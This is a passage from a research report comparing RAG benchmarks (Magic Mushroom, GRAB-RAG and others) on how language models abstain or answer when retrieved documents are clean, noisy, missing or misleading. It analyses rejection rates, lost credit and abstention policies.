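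| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.9 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 5.4 | 58.8 / 8.3 | 28.9 / 16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 84.2 / 7.5 | 80.4 / 6.8 | 57.6 / 18.6 | 28.0 / 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.3 / 9.3 | 79.8 / 8.8 | 52.2 / 25.4 | 14.2 / 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.8 / 8.9 | 82.5 / 6.5 | 61.9 / 12.8 | 17.5 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.2 / 7.8 | 81.5 / 8.7 | 57.9 / 26.6 | 17.9 / 48.6 |

Correctness falls slowly up to a noise ratio of 50% and then much faster. The rejection rates show that the fall has different causes in different models. Between no noise and 90% noise, Llama 3.1 8B loses 39.2 points of correctness while its rejection rate rises by only 2.3 points. Nearly all of its decline is therefore lost credit on questions it attempted. Qwen2.5-7B loses 45.2 points, but its rejection rate rises by 24.1, so abstentions account for more than half of its decline. An accuracy score alone would show two similar falls.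 (This makes it a little more likely that the decline of Llama 3 8B in the study by Caldas and de Souza also consisted mostly of wrong answers, although the model version and the prompt were different.)

With no noise, Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smallest models, has the highest correctness, at 88.0. DeepSeek-V3, which is hundreds of times larger, scores 84.8. Qwen2.5-1.5B leads only because it abstains less. It attempts almost every question and loses 11.4 points of credit on those attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 loses 6.3. On attempted questions alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 88.5 and DeepSeek-V3 scores 93.1.

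When all the documents are noise, Qwen2.5-1.5B still abstains on only 2.7% of questions and loses 86.8 points of credit, the most of the ten. DeepSeek-R1 loses the least, at 33.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B loses 76.1, even though its correctness is almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's (18.0 and 17.9).

Llama 3.2 1B has the opposite problem. It abstains on 34.1% of questions when all ten documents contain the answer and on 32.9% when none do, so a user can infer almost nothing about the documents from its abstentions. It also isn't especially reliable when it does answer. With no noise, it scores 63.3 on attempted questions, 25 points below Qwen2.5-1.5B.

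Zhang and colleagues describe the Llama models as "aggressive" and the Qwen models as "conservative". The two smallest models don't fit this description, since the smallest Llama abstains often and the smallest Qwen hardly ever does.

### Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B

The description fits the next models up, which are close enough in size to compare directly. The table gives their results at all seven noise ratios, with lost credit and accuracy on attempted questions calculated from the published figures:

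| Noise | Llama: correctness / rejection | Llama: lost credit | Llama: accuracy on attempted | Qwen: correctness / rejection | Qwen: lost credit | Qwen: accuracy on attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1 / 2.4 | 13.5 | 86.2 | 72.7 / 13.8 | 13.5 | 84.3 |
| 10% | 81.1 / 2.9 | 16.0 | 83.5 | 70.5 / 14.7 | 14.8 | 82.6 |
| 30% | 76.8 / 3.0 | 20.2 | 79.2 | 67.7 / 15.4 | 16.9 | 80.0 |
| 50% | 73.9 / 2.7 | 23.4 | 76.0 | 62.9 / 18.3 | 18.8 | 77.0 |
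| 70% | 59.9 / 3.4 | 36.7 | 62.0 | 41.6 / 30.7 | 27.7 | 60.0 |
| 90% | 44.9 / 4.7 | 50.4 | 47.1 | 27.5 / 37.9 | 34.6 | 44.3 |
| 100% | 18.0 / 5.9 | 76.1 | 19.1 | 7.4 / 45.2 | 47.4 | 13.5 |

With no noise, Llama is 11.4 points ahead on correctness, but Qwen's rejection rate is 11.4 points higher, and both models lose 13.5 points of credit on the questions they answer. The whole difference in correctness therefore corresponds to questions on which Qwen abstained despite having ten gold documents. Correctness alone would suggest that Qwen makes many more mistakes when reading good documents.

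When all the documents are noise, Llama is still ahead on correctness, by 10.6 points, but it now loses 76.1 points of credit while Qwen loses 47.4. Choosing Llama for its higher correctness would mean accepting far more bad answers whenever the search fails. Which model is preferable depends on how often that happens and how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

Qwen gives fewer wrong answers than Llama because it attempts fewer questions. The answers it does give are about as likely to be wrong as Llama's. Up to 90% noise, the two models' accuracy on attempted questions never differs by more than three points, and Llama is slightly ahead at four of the six levels.

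We can check this by supposing that Llama withheld answers at random. At 90% noise, its coverage would have to fall from 95.3% to 62.1% to match Qwen's. Its accuracy on attempted questions would stay at 47.1, so its correctness would be about 29.3 and its lost credit about 32.8. Qwen's figures are 27.5 and 34.6, both slightly worse.

This doesn't prove that Qwen abstains at random, because the two models may differ in ability as well as caution. Suppose Qwen had to answer every question at 90% noise. If it did as well on the questions it had declined as on the others, its correctness would be 44.3, almost the same as Llama's. Qwen would then be as able as Llama but poor at judging when to abstain. If it got all the declined questions wrong, its correctness would stay at 27.5, and it would be a weaker model with excellent judgement. The published averages fit both possibilities. Telling them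 apart would require a run whose prompt doesn't allow abstention, or at least results for individual questions.

The two models' accuracy on attempted questions also stays similar when the mixture of noise changes. Zhang and colleagues built four fixed mixtures to imitate different kinds of search results. Two of them have the same noise ratio of 70%, but distracting documents make up 30% of the context in one and 10% in the other. In the mixture with more distracting documents, correctness is 46.8 for Llama and 36.6 for Qwen, and accuracy on attempted questions is 48.4 and 51.4. In the mixture with fewer, correctness rises to 75.2 and 63.4, and accuracy on attempted questions rises to 77.1 and 76.0. The type of noise in these mixtures affects the scores far more than the choice between the two models does.

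### From lost credit to wrong answers

Because answers receive graded scores, the lost credit gives only a range for how many were wrong or incomplete. A completely wrong answer loses all of its credit, an answer that scores 1 loses 80%, and an answer that scores 3 loses 40%. If abstentions score zero, 13.5 points of lost credit could mean that 13.5% of questions got completely wrong answers, or that 33.75% got answers that only lacked some detail. In general, the share of questions with imperfect answers is between 1 and 2.5 times the lost credit, and it can't exceed the coverage.

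The equal 13.5 points for Llama and Qwen might therefore hide a real difference. One model could be giving a few badly wrong answers and the other many slightly incomplete ones. That difference would matter to users and to anyone judging how serious a failure is.

At 100% noise, Llama gave imperfect answers to between 76.1% and 94.1% of the questions, and Qwen to between 47.4% and 54.8%. The ranges don't overlap, so Llama certainly gave more imperfect answers. At 90% noise, the ranges overlap (50.4% to 95.3% for Llama and 34.6% to 62.1% for Qwen), so Llama likely gave more, but this isn't certain.

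The instructions to GPT-4 don't mention abstentions, but one result supports the assumption that they score zero. Without documents, Llama 3.2 1B abstained on 79.3% of the multi-hop questions and had a correctness of only 5.9. If every abstention had scored 1, the abstentions alone would have produced a correctness of 15.9, so most of them must have scored zero.

Publishing the number of replies with each score would remove the uncertainty.

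### Noise documents compared with no documents

Zhang and colleagues also gave six of the models the single-hop questions with no documents at all. The prompt still told them to decline if they weren't certain. This makes it possible to ask whether a completely failed search is worse than no search:

| Model | No documents: correctness / rejection | Lost credit | Only noise: correctness / rejection | Lost credit |
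|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.3 / 65.6 | 18.1 | 7.4 / 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 / 14.8 | 48.4 | 18.0 / 5.9 | 76.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 27.5 / 15.2 | 57.3 | 22.7 / 13.0 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.8 / 7.2 | 38.0 | 28.9 / 16.8 | 54.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 54.1 / 10.0 | 35.9 | 28.0 / 30.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.2 / 34.7 | 24.1 | 14.2 / 45.3 | 40.5 |

Every model has lower correctness with ten noise documents than with none. The three large models abstain more often when they receive noise, which is a sensible response to poor evidence, but the three small models abstain less often. Qwen2.5-7B declines 65.6% of the questions when it has no documents, but only 45.2% after reading ten that don't support the answer. Six models are too few to establish a rule about size, but these small models did worse on both measures after a failed search than with no search.

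Some of the extra errors are answers copied from distracting documents, not hallucinations in the narrow sense.

A further analysis follows the questions that a model could answer without documents. It measures how much of their credit the model loses by giving worse answers after retrieval, how much it loses by abstaining, and how much it gains on questions it had previously got wrong. (The first of these is called the "hallucination rate" in the benchmark, a broader use of the term than in this report.) With only noise, the figures for Llama 3.1 8B are:

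36.8 − 23.4 (worse answers) − 0.8 (abstentions) + 5.5 (gains) = 18.1

This matches the published correctness of 18.0, apart from rounding. The corresponding sum for Qwen2.5-7B is:

16.3 − 6.3 (worse answers) − 6.8 (abstentions) + 4.1 (gains) = 7.3

Llama gave worse answers to most of the questions it had answered correctly before, while Qwen, which had fewer correct answers to lose, split its losses about evenly between worse answers and abstentions. A single accuracy score can't show this breakdown, and neither can correctness and the rejection rate together, because they don't track individual questions.

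### Multi-hop questions

The plain-RAG results for multi-hop questions cover only Llama models, including the two distilled ones. Each cell again gives correctness and then the rejection rate:

| Model | No documents | No noise | 60% noise | 80% noise | Only noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.9 / 79.3 | 34.9 / 34.3 | 35.4 / 31.2 | 31.9 / 31.2 | 26.6 / 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.1 / 51.7 | 84.1 / 3.0 | 78.3 / 4.8 | 68.7 / 4.0 | 51.2 / 11.5 |
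| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 27.9 / 17.5 | 83.9 / 7.0 | 84.6 / 2.3 | 68.6 / 2.0 | 44.6 / 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.7 / 14.3 | 90.9 / 2.5 | 92.3 / 1.2 | 80.6 / 1.8 | 65.9 / 5.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 51.1 / 12.7 | 89.0 / 6.3 | 89.8 / 2.8 | 76.9 / 2.8 | 55.1 / 13.2 |

Llama 3.2 1B again abstains on about a third of the questions whatever the documents contain. The larger models do better than the smaller ones at high noise ratios, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they reason better.

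In the last column, Llama 3.1 8B has a correctness of 51.2 on multi-hop questions with only noise, against 18.0 on single-hop questions, even though multi-hop questions should be harder. It also does twice as well with ten noise documents as with none. The way the noise was made may explain this. For single-hop questions, GPT-4 was given the question and the answer and told to replace the facts that mattered. For multi-hop questions, it was given only a document and told to change its meaning. Human reviewers checked that the answer had been replaced, but other useful facts may have survived. If so, "only noise" means different things in the two halves of the benchmark.

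The change in rejection rate is also part of the explanation. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B abstains on 51.7% of the multi-hop questions and scores 52.0 on those it attempts. With only noise documents, it abstains on 11.5% and scores 57.9 on its attempts. If its score per attempt had stayed at 52.0, answering more questions would still have raised its correctness from 25.1 to 46.0. About 21 of the 26 points it gained can therefore be attributed to answering more questions, but its lost credit also rose, from 23.2 to 37.3. A reader who saw only the correctness score might conclude that the noise documents had doubled the model's knowledge.

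## Abstaining when the answer is in the documents

Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 13.8% of the single-hop questions in Magic Mushroom even when all ten documents contained the answer. The rejection rate doesn't show why. The model may have failed to find or use the evidence, the prompt may have demanded more certainty than documents can give, or tuning may have taught the model to decline too readily. When the context also contains noise, that noise may make good evidence look doubtful. These causes need different fixes, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

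### Pandey's test of five small models

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tried to remove the effect of search by giving models passages that were certain to contain the answer. The study used five models, with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, and 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. Pandey cut a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia into 500,000 passages of 100 words. For 756 of the questions, some passage contained the reference answer as a string, and Pandey put that passage at the top of the context. Pandey ran this test on four of the models. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, received only ordinary search results and scored lower with them than with no documents.

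Each model also answered every question without documents, which separates the questions it could answer alone from those where it needed the passage. The score is exact match, which counts a reply as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Figures below are percentages, and the shares of all questions are estimates calculated from the published scores.

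| | SmolLM2-360M | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, questions it couldn't answer alone | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Exact match, questions it could answer alone | 0.0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Abstentions, share of failures | 0 | 20 | 7 | 24 |
| Abstentions, share of all questions | 0 | 17 | 6 | 19 |
| Replies unrelated to the passage, share of failures | 100 | 64 | 73 | 61 |
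| Replies unrelated to the passage, share of all questions | 100 | 56 | 60 | 47 |

The published abstention figures are shares of failures, so they aren't rejection rates. The 7B model could answer 18.5% of the questions alone, which makes its overall score about:

0.185 × 58.4 + 0.815 × 14.6 = 22.7%

It failed on the other 77% of the questions, and 24% of those failures is about 19% of all the questions. The two figures would be much further apart for a model that rarely failed.

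Abstention was also the smaller problem, because most failures were replies with no meaningful overlap with the passage. Pandey takes this as a sign that the model ignored the passage. Asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model described the peninsula as a large body of water between the North Sea and the Baltic. Even if every abstention in this test had been a correct answer, more than half of the replies would still have been failures.

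### Why the scores are so low

The 14.6% score is far below the 72.7% correctness that the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, had in Magic Mushroom with no noise. Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions, because the 14.6% covers only questions the model couldn't answer without documents. Exact-match grading explains some of the rest. It marks a reply such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" wrong, while GPT-4 as a grader would probably give it at least partial credit. When Pandey counted partial matches and wordy correct answers, the score rose to about 21%.

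The four models also ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, which could have made them worse. But *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) reports far better results with exact match, 4-bit weights and questions from the same two collections. Its three models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, attempted 91.7% of the questions when given only gold passages and no instruction about abstaining, and 56.9% of their attempts matched the reference answer. That is about 52% of all questions, compared with 22.7% for Pandey's 7B model. Setiawan required the models to put the answer in a separate field, which helps with exact match, but scoring and compression together can't explain most of the difference.

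The passages can probably explain the difference between Setiawan's and Pandey's results. Annotators had marked Setiawan's passages as evidence for the answer, whereas Pandey only required a passage to contain the answer string. A passage about a Canberra football club contains "Canberra" without supporting any claim about Australia's capital. Pandey's figure of 75.6% of questions with a matching passage is also suspiciously high for a sample of only 2% of Wikipedia. Pandey's embedding search found a matching passage in its top twenty results for only about 34% of the questions. The search therefore missed the matching passages for more than half of the questions that had one, which would be odd if those passages really answered the questions.

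Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental, and reports that removing the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed the scores by no more than one point. That check would miss the problem if incidental matches were common. Where a match was incidental, the model may have been right to abstain. For example, the 3B model replied that it couldn't determine from the context who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*. The passage included Andrew Lloyd Webber's name, but the name alone wouldn't be enough to answer the question. The estimates of 17%, 6% and 19% are therefore best treated as upper limits on over-abstention in this test.

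### What "clean context" means

Magic Mushroom's advantage over Pandey's test goes beyond scoring, because a model that misreads one of its ten gold documents has nine more chances.

Other studies use the word "clean" more loosely still. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) searched Wikipedia with the question and its correct answer combined, and took three of the best-matching passages without checking that they supported the answer. Given these passages, Llama 3.1 8B lost 41.7% of the correct answers it had given without documents, and the much larger GPT-4o lost 37.8%. These losses include both wrong answers and any abstentions. Similar losses in models of such different sizes suggest that the passages were at least partly responsible. *In RAG We Trust?*, which studies the effects of tampering with retrieved text, uses "clean"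 to mean only that nobody has tampered with the text. One of its questions, about the escalators in the Burj Khalifa, has no supporting passage in the collection.

| Study | Best-case context | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten rewordings of the gold document | Grades from GPT-4 |
| Setiawan | One or two annotated gold passages, repeated to fill five places | Exact match |
| Pandey | A passage that contains the answer string, placed first | Exact match |
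| Yigit-Sert | Three search results for the question plus its answer, unchecked | A person judges the meaning |
| *In RAG We Trust?* | The top three search results, without tampering | Keywords, allowing for negation |

An abstention in the first two rows is almost certainly over-abstention. In the other three, it may be the right reply to an unhelpful passage. Anyone who reports a rejection rate for clean context should therefore state how they chose the passages, whether anyone checked them, and what else was in the context.

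### Evidence the model doesn't find or use

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest examples of models missing evidence. Its 54 answerable questions, in Japanese and English, concern invented companies and products, so models can't answer from memory, and people checked that the documents supported each answer. Small and medium-sized models sometimes declined to answer when the documents had no wording that obviously matched the question. When the researchers split a large table into pieces and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed to extract the data and often abstained, even though each piece repeated the column headings.

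Averaged over the two languages, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 21.3% of the answerable questions. Itai and colleagues suggest that small models abstain because they reason less well and decline to answer when unsure. This conjecture probably isn't the full explanation, because in their own results Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 abstained even more often, on 25.9%, although it answered far more of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1 mini abstained on only 2.8%. There are so few questions that each one changes a model's rate in either language by almost two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

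A model may also detect the evidence and still decline. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) built contexts of five documents that contained one answer, no answer or two conflicting answers, with invented names in place of the real ones. They trained a simple classifier to tell the three cases apart using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the prompt. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1, the classifier recognised 86% of the answerable cases, but the model's replies treated only 41% of them as answerable, averaged over four prompts.

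The gap was narrower for Qwen3-4B, a small model, with 85% for the classifier and 73% for the model's own replies. Most of the smaller models in the study had the opposite fault and answered everything, regardless of the prompt's instructions. This mechanism is therefore better established for larger models. The evidence for it is also limited, because the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples and may have found a pattern that the model doesn't use when it writes a reply. However, Huq and colleagues found that altering the activations changed the models' behaviour, which suggests that the activations matter to some extent.

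Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B did worse when the gold document was in the middle of the context, while Llama 3.1 8B was unaffected. Document position can't explain Qwen's abstentions with ten gold documents, though, since every position then contains the answer.

Sometimes the retrieval method, rather than the model, causes the abstention. Zhang and colleagues also tested SKR and DRAGIN, two add-on methods that change when a system uses retrieval. With the same ten gold documents per question, SKR raised Qwen2.5-7B's rejection rate from 13.8% to 55.8%, and DRAGIN raised it to 66.8%. The model had declined 65.6% of the questions when it had no documents, so these methods seem to have often kept it from benefiting from the evidence. Zhang and colleagues likewise suspect that the methods filter out useful documents along with the noise.

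### Prompts that demand certainty

The demand for certainty in Magic Mushroom's prompt is a plausible reason that models abstain even when the documents contain the answer, but nobody seems to have tested this by running the benchmark without it.

Good evidence shows that wording in general affects how often models abstain. In Setiawan's experiment, adding one rule about abstaining when the context was insufficient cut the share of questions attempted with gold passages from 91.7% to 79.3%. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports a larger effect from the wording of a conversation. When a user insisted on a claim and asked the model to confirm it, OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often than with no such hint, given the same kind of evidence. But that evidence was neutral, so many of the extra abstentions may have been reasonable. The scoring also counted "I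 can't confirm that" as an abstention, although it is a fair reply to a request for confirmation.

Models can abstain without a strict prompt. Pandey's default prompt was only "Answer based on the provided context", with no mention of declining, yet the 1.5B and 7B models declined to answer nearly a fifth of the questions. Even this mild wording may have made them less likely to use what they learned in training.

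### Noise beside the evidence

A model might also abstain because poor documents make it distrust a good one, but irrelevant text doesn't seem to be enough to cause this. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered every question when the context had one gold document and nine irrelevant ones. With ten irrelevant documents and no gold document, it abstained on 36.3% of questions.

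Setiawan found only a slightly larger effect after replacing two of the five gold passages with on-topic passages that lacked the answer. Models then abstained on 8.7% of the questions they had answered correctly with clean context under the abstention rule. This measure captures new abstentions but not new attempts, because it excludes questions the models had originally declined. Over all questions, the attempted share barely moved, from 79.3% to 79.0%, so most of the 8.7% reflects a change in which questions the models declined. Similarly, in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), placing random distractors beside the supporting passage reduced the share of fully correct and supported answers to legal questions by only two to three points.

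Contradictory documents may have a different effect. In Magic Mushroom, where some of the noise supports false answers, Qwen2.5-7B's rejection rate more than doubled between no noise and 70% noise, although three gold documents remained. But the number of gold documents also fell, and Llama 3.1 8B's rejection rate hardly changed. The contradictions plausibly made Qwen less likely to rely on the documents, but this still needs a test that increases only the contradictions and keeps the gold documents fixed.

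### A habit learned in tuning

The best causal evidence concerns tuning, because researchers can train copies of one model differently and compare them. Zhou and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, called R-tuning, they found questions that the model got wrong and trained it to reply "I don't know" to them, with no documents in the prompt. Other versions used the same training questions with documents added. The table gives the over-refusal rate, which covers only questions the model could originally answer from memory, and then the rejection rate over all questions, in percent:

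| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One gold, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.0 / 2.7 | 35.5 / 36.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| R-tuning | 10.5 / 19.0 | 67.8 / 71.7 | 6.6 / 7.0 |
| With irrelevant documents only | 3.9 / 10.3 | 27.0 / 42.3 | 17.1 / 23.0 |
| With irrelevant-only and mixed contexts | 0.0 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

In the last column the answer is always in the context, so every abstention is over-abstention. The original model never abstained here, but the rate was 7.0% after R-tuning and 23.0% after training with only irrelevant documents. Those two models had learned to abstain when they didn't know the answer themselves, and they sometimes did so even when the context supplied it. Over-abstention disappeared when the training also included contexts with a gold document and the correct answer as the target.

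This shows that tuning can cause over-abstention, but not that it caused the abstentions of the ordinary models that people download. Pandey suspects that it did, because abstentions fell from 20% of failures at 1.5B to 7% at 3B and then rose to 24% at 7B. That pattern is hard to attribute to size, and the three Qwen models may have been tuned differently, but the study has no direct evidence of this.

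*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) tested abstention without documents by adding the option "Cannot be determined" to multiple-choice science questions on which it was never correct. The small model SmolLM2-1.7B chose it 7.1% of the time. After preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, the model chose it 86.5% of the time, and adding the option lowered its accuracy by 49 points. Another tuned version of the same model chose it only 1.5% of the time. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a model's rejection rate is not fixed by its size or architecture.

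### Declining questions the model can answer alone

Useless documents can also make a model decline questions that it could answer without them, as the over-refusal figures above show for Qwen2.5-7B. With ten irrelevant documents, it answered 50.0% of those questions wrongly and only about one in seven correctly. As in Pandey's test, wrong answers were more common than abstentions.

A more extreme case is *In RAG We Trust?*, whose model abstained on every run with off-topic text. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and each condition used the same 37 distinct questions, some of them repeated:

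| Context | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Top three search results | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| Three irrelevant passages | 0.0 | 100.0 |

When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents, but replied "Not enough information" when given search results that did not address the question.

The prompt instructed the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and supplied the wording to use when the context fell short. Abstaining every time the passages are irrelevant follows that instruction, which is also the paper's interpretation, so it shouldn't be counted as a failure of the model. In the condition without documents, the prompt instead told the model to use its own knowledge. Because both the documents and the instruction changed, the experiment can't separate their effects on the difference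 between 83.7% and 0.0%. If users would prefer the Kaepernick answer, the developer should try changing the instruction before concluding that the model is at fault.

Obedience explains the results of Zhou and colleagues much less well. When all ten documents were irrelevant, a model that answered only from the documents would have abstained on every question, but Qwen abstained on 36.3%. A model that combined the documents with its own knowledge would have abstained mainly on the questions it couldn't answer alone. Those questions made up about half of the test and only about half of Qwen's abstentions, which is no better than abstaining at random. Qwen's pattern of abstention is therefore an error under both the context-only standard and the combined standard.

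Irrelevant text may interfere with a small model's recall even when the prompt allows the model to ignore it. Pandey told Qwen2.5-3B to use the context only if it helped and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge. On questions where the search results lacked the answer, the model's exact match was 3.8%, the same as with the default prompt. Without any documents, it scored 10.0% on those questions. The test had only 200 questions in all, and Pandey didn't report how many of the lost answers became abstentions.

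Unhelpful documents don't always make a model abstain more. In *CLADE* (2026), a page that didn't mention the required fact raised abstention by 28.5 points over no page, averaged across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A page that gave only a broader category, such as the family a disease belongs to, raised it by 14.7 points, and many of the extra answers were wrong. In *Magic Mushroom*, Qwen2.5-7B abstained less often with ten noise documents than with none. To tell whether an abstention follows the prompt's instructions or is an error, a tester would need to run the same questions with irrelevant documents and with none, using both a prompt that permits the use of memory and one that forbids it.

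## Answering confidently when the documents are poor

The opposite failure is to answer when the documents don't support the answer. Poor documents can cause this through *missing evidence*, where no document in the context gives any answer to the question, or *misleading evidence*, where at least one document gives a false answer.

Suppose the retriever returns five notes for the ferry question, covering fares, timetables and the ferry to Gannet Island. A model can tell from reading them that none gives the year the Skerry Island ferry started. If one note is replaced with the false sentence "The Skerry Island ferry made its first crossing from Port Hallam in 1948," the model still has no good basis for an answer, but nothing in the text shows that the date is wrong.

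A model that checks only whether the context seems to contain an answer will abstain in the first case and reply "1948" in the second. The check works correctly both times, because a context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. To catch the error, the model needs something to compare the document with, such as its parametric knowledge or a conflicting document.

### How GRAB-RAG separates the two

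The experiment by Setiawan described earlier is part of GRAB-RAG, the Graded Abstention Benchmark for Retrieval-Augmented Generation, which tests the same questions with both kinds of poor evidence. It puts 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA to the same three models, Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question comes with five passages, in four conditions:

| Condition | Passages | Expected response |
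|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Gold passages in all five places | Answer |
| Degraded | Gold passages in three places, two on-topic search results without the answer | Answer |
| Missing | Five on-topic search results without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One gold passage edited to support a false answer, four on-topic search results without the answer | Abstain |

The edit swaps the answer for something of the same kind. For example, it changes the date of Mount Etna's last eruption from 16 March 2017 to 1997, and the president of India from Ram Nath Kovind to Jaime Jarrín. A clean swap was possible for 202 of the Natural Questions and 330 of the HotpotQA questions, so the comparison of missing with misleading evidence covers only those 532. They are easier than the rest, which if anything should help the models.

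Some swaps are unconvincing, such as one that changes Indonesia's opponent from the Dutch Empire to the Samuel Adams Brewery. Setiawan checked 200 edited passages by hand and judged 13% of them broken. Models answered slightly more often on the passages that passed than on the full set (34.1% against 33.0%, averaged over all policies), so the broken swaps don't explain the results.

The benchmark compares five abstention policies:

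- *No rule* tells the model to answer using only the context and gives no guidance on when to abstain.
- *Abstention rule* adds that the model should abstain if the context does not contain enough information.
- *Reasoned abstention* asks the model to work through whether the context is sufficient before it decides.
- *Answer comparison* applies the abstention rule, then puts the question to the model again without documents. If the two answers conflict, the system abstains.
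- *Contradiction check* also obtains an answer without documents, then uses a separate model to judge whether any retrieved passage contradicts it. If one does, the system abstains.

Under the last two policies, the system keeps the answer based on the documents if the model abstains without them or reports a confidence below 50 out of 100.

Every policy requires a field that says either "answer" or "abstain", so even the policy with no rule presents abstention as an option.

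Setiawan uses two error measures. Hallucination-when-should-abstain (HwSA) applies to the missing and misleading conditions, and false abstention cost (FAC) applies to the supportive and degraded ones:

- HwSA = questions the model answers ÷ all questions in the condition
- FAC = capable questions on which the model abstains ÷ all capable questions

A question is "capable" for a model if the model answers it correctly in the supportive condition under the abstention rule. This avoids penalizing a model for abstaining on questions it couldn't answer anyway.

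HwSA counts every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one from memory, so it measures the model's coverage in that condition. FAC is always zero for the abstention rule in the supportive condition, because a model can't answer a question correctly and abstain on it in the same run. Unnecessary abstentions on good documents therefore show up only in the share of questions attempted.

### Results under the abstention rule

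The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered under the abstention rule. The supportive column covers all 500 questions in each set.

| Model | Question set | Missing | Misleading | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Natural Questions | 1.0 | 43.1 | 56.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | HotpotQA | 0.0 | 13.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.0 | 71.3 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.0 | 19.4 | 87.0 |
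| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.0 | 74.3 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.9 | 27.9 | 89.2 |

With missing evidence, no model answered more than 1% of the questions. One edited passage raised the average share answered to 41.6% when the six rows are weighted equally, or about 36.5% when all questions are weighted equally. Models answered more often with misleading evidence than with missing evidence in all 30 combinations of model, question set and policy.

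Under this rule, 63% of the answers based on misleading contexts repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct, so most of the mistakes were copied from the context.

The average rate is much higher on Natural Questions (62.9%) than on HotpotQA (20.3%). Setiawan suggests that a swap in a multi-hop question often breaks the chain of facts, and that a model may notice the inconsistency. A simpler explanation is that the misleading context includes only one of the two gold passages for each HotpotQA question, in edited form, so part of the evidence is also missing. A sufficiency check could then reject the context because it is incomplete, without detecting the false information. If so, Natural Questions is the cleaner test, and the 41.6% average across both sets understates how often these models accept a false passage that seems to answer the question.

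It is debatable how much of this reflects a flaw in the models. Without documents, they answered only 12.0% of the 532 questions correctly, so they usually lacked the knowledge to recognize the false statement. A careful person given only the same five passages would often have accepted it too. The result shows that an instruction to abstain can't protect users from false documents, but it doesn't show that the models ignored signs that the documents were false.

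GRAB-RAG also lacks a useful control, a context with one *true* gold passage among four on-topic results. Llama 3.1 8B answered 90.6% of the Natural Questions in the degraded condition and 74.3% in the misleading one. The difference might mean that it sometimes detected the error, or only that it answers less often with one supporting passage among five than with three.

### What the instruction costs

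The abstention rule cut attempts on supportive contexts from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that became abstentions across the three models, 205 (54.2%) had been wrong under exact match and 173 (45.8%) had been correct. One of the correct answers was "Jordan Fisher", the halftime performer at the Pro Bowl.

Those 173 lost answers equal 5.8% of the 3,000 attempts the three models could have made. The rule was somewhat more likely to remove wrong answers than correct ones. Without it, 56.9% of the answers to supportive contexts were correct, compared with 45.8% of the ones it removed. That is a small difference for a rule meant to stop only unsupported answers, and exact match slightly overstates it, since many of the answers marked wrong were near misses.

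The benefit was a fall from 58.2% to 41.6% in answers to misleading contexts. The rule thus made the models more cautious about good and bad documents alike, though more so about the bad ones. The other policies shift this balance further, as these averages over the three models and two question sets show (in percent):

| Policy | Answered, missing | Answered, misleading | Attempted, supportive | FAC, supportive | FAC, degraded |
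|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6.2 | 58.2 | 91.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Abstention rule | 0.3 | 41.6 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Reasoned abstention | 0.0 | 37.8 | 78.5 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Answer comparison | 0.1 | 13.3 | 33.4 | 49.8 | 55.7 |
| Contradiction check | 0.2 | 14.0 | 54.7 | 31.0 | 51.4 |

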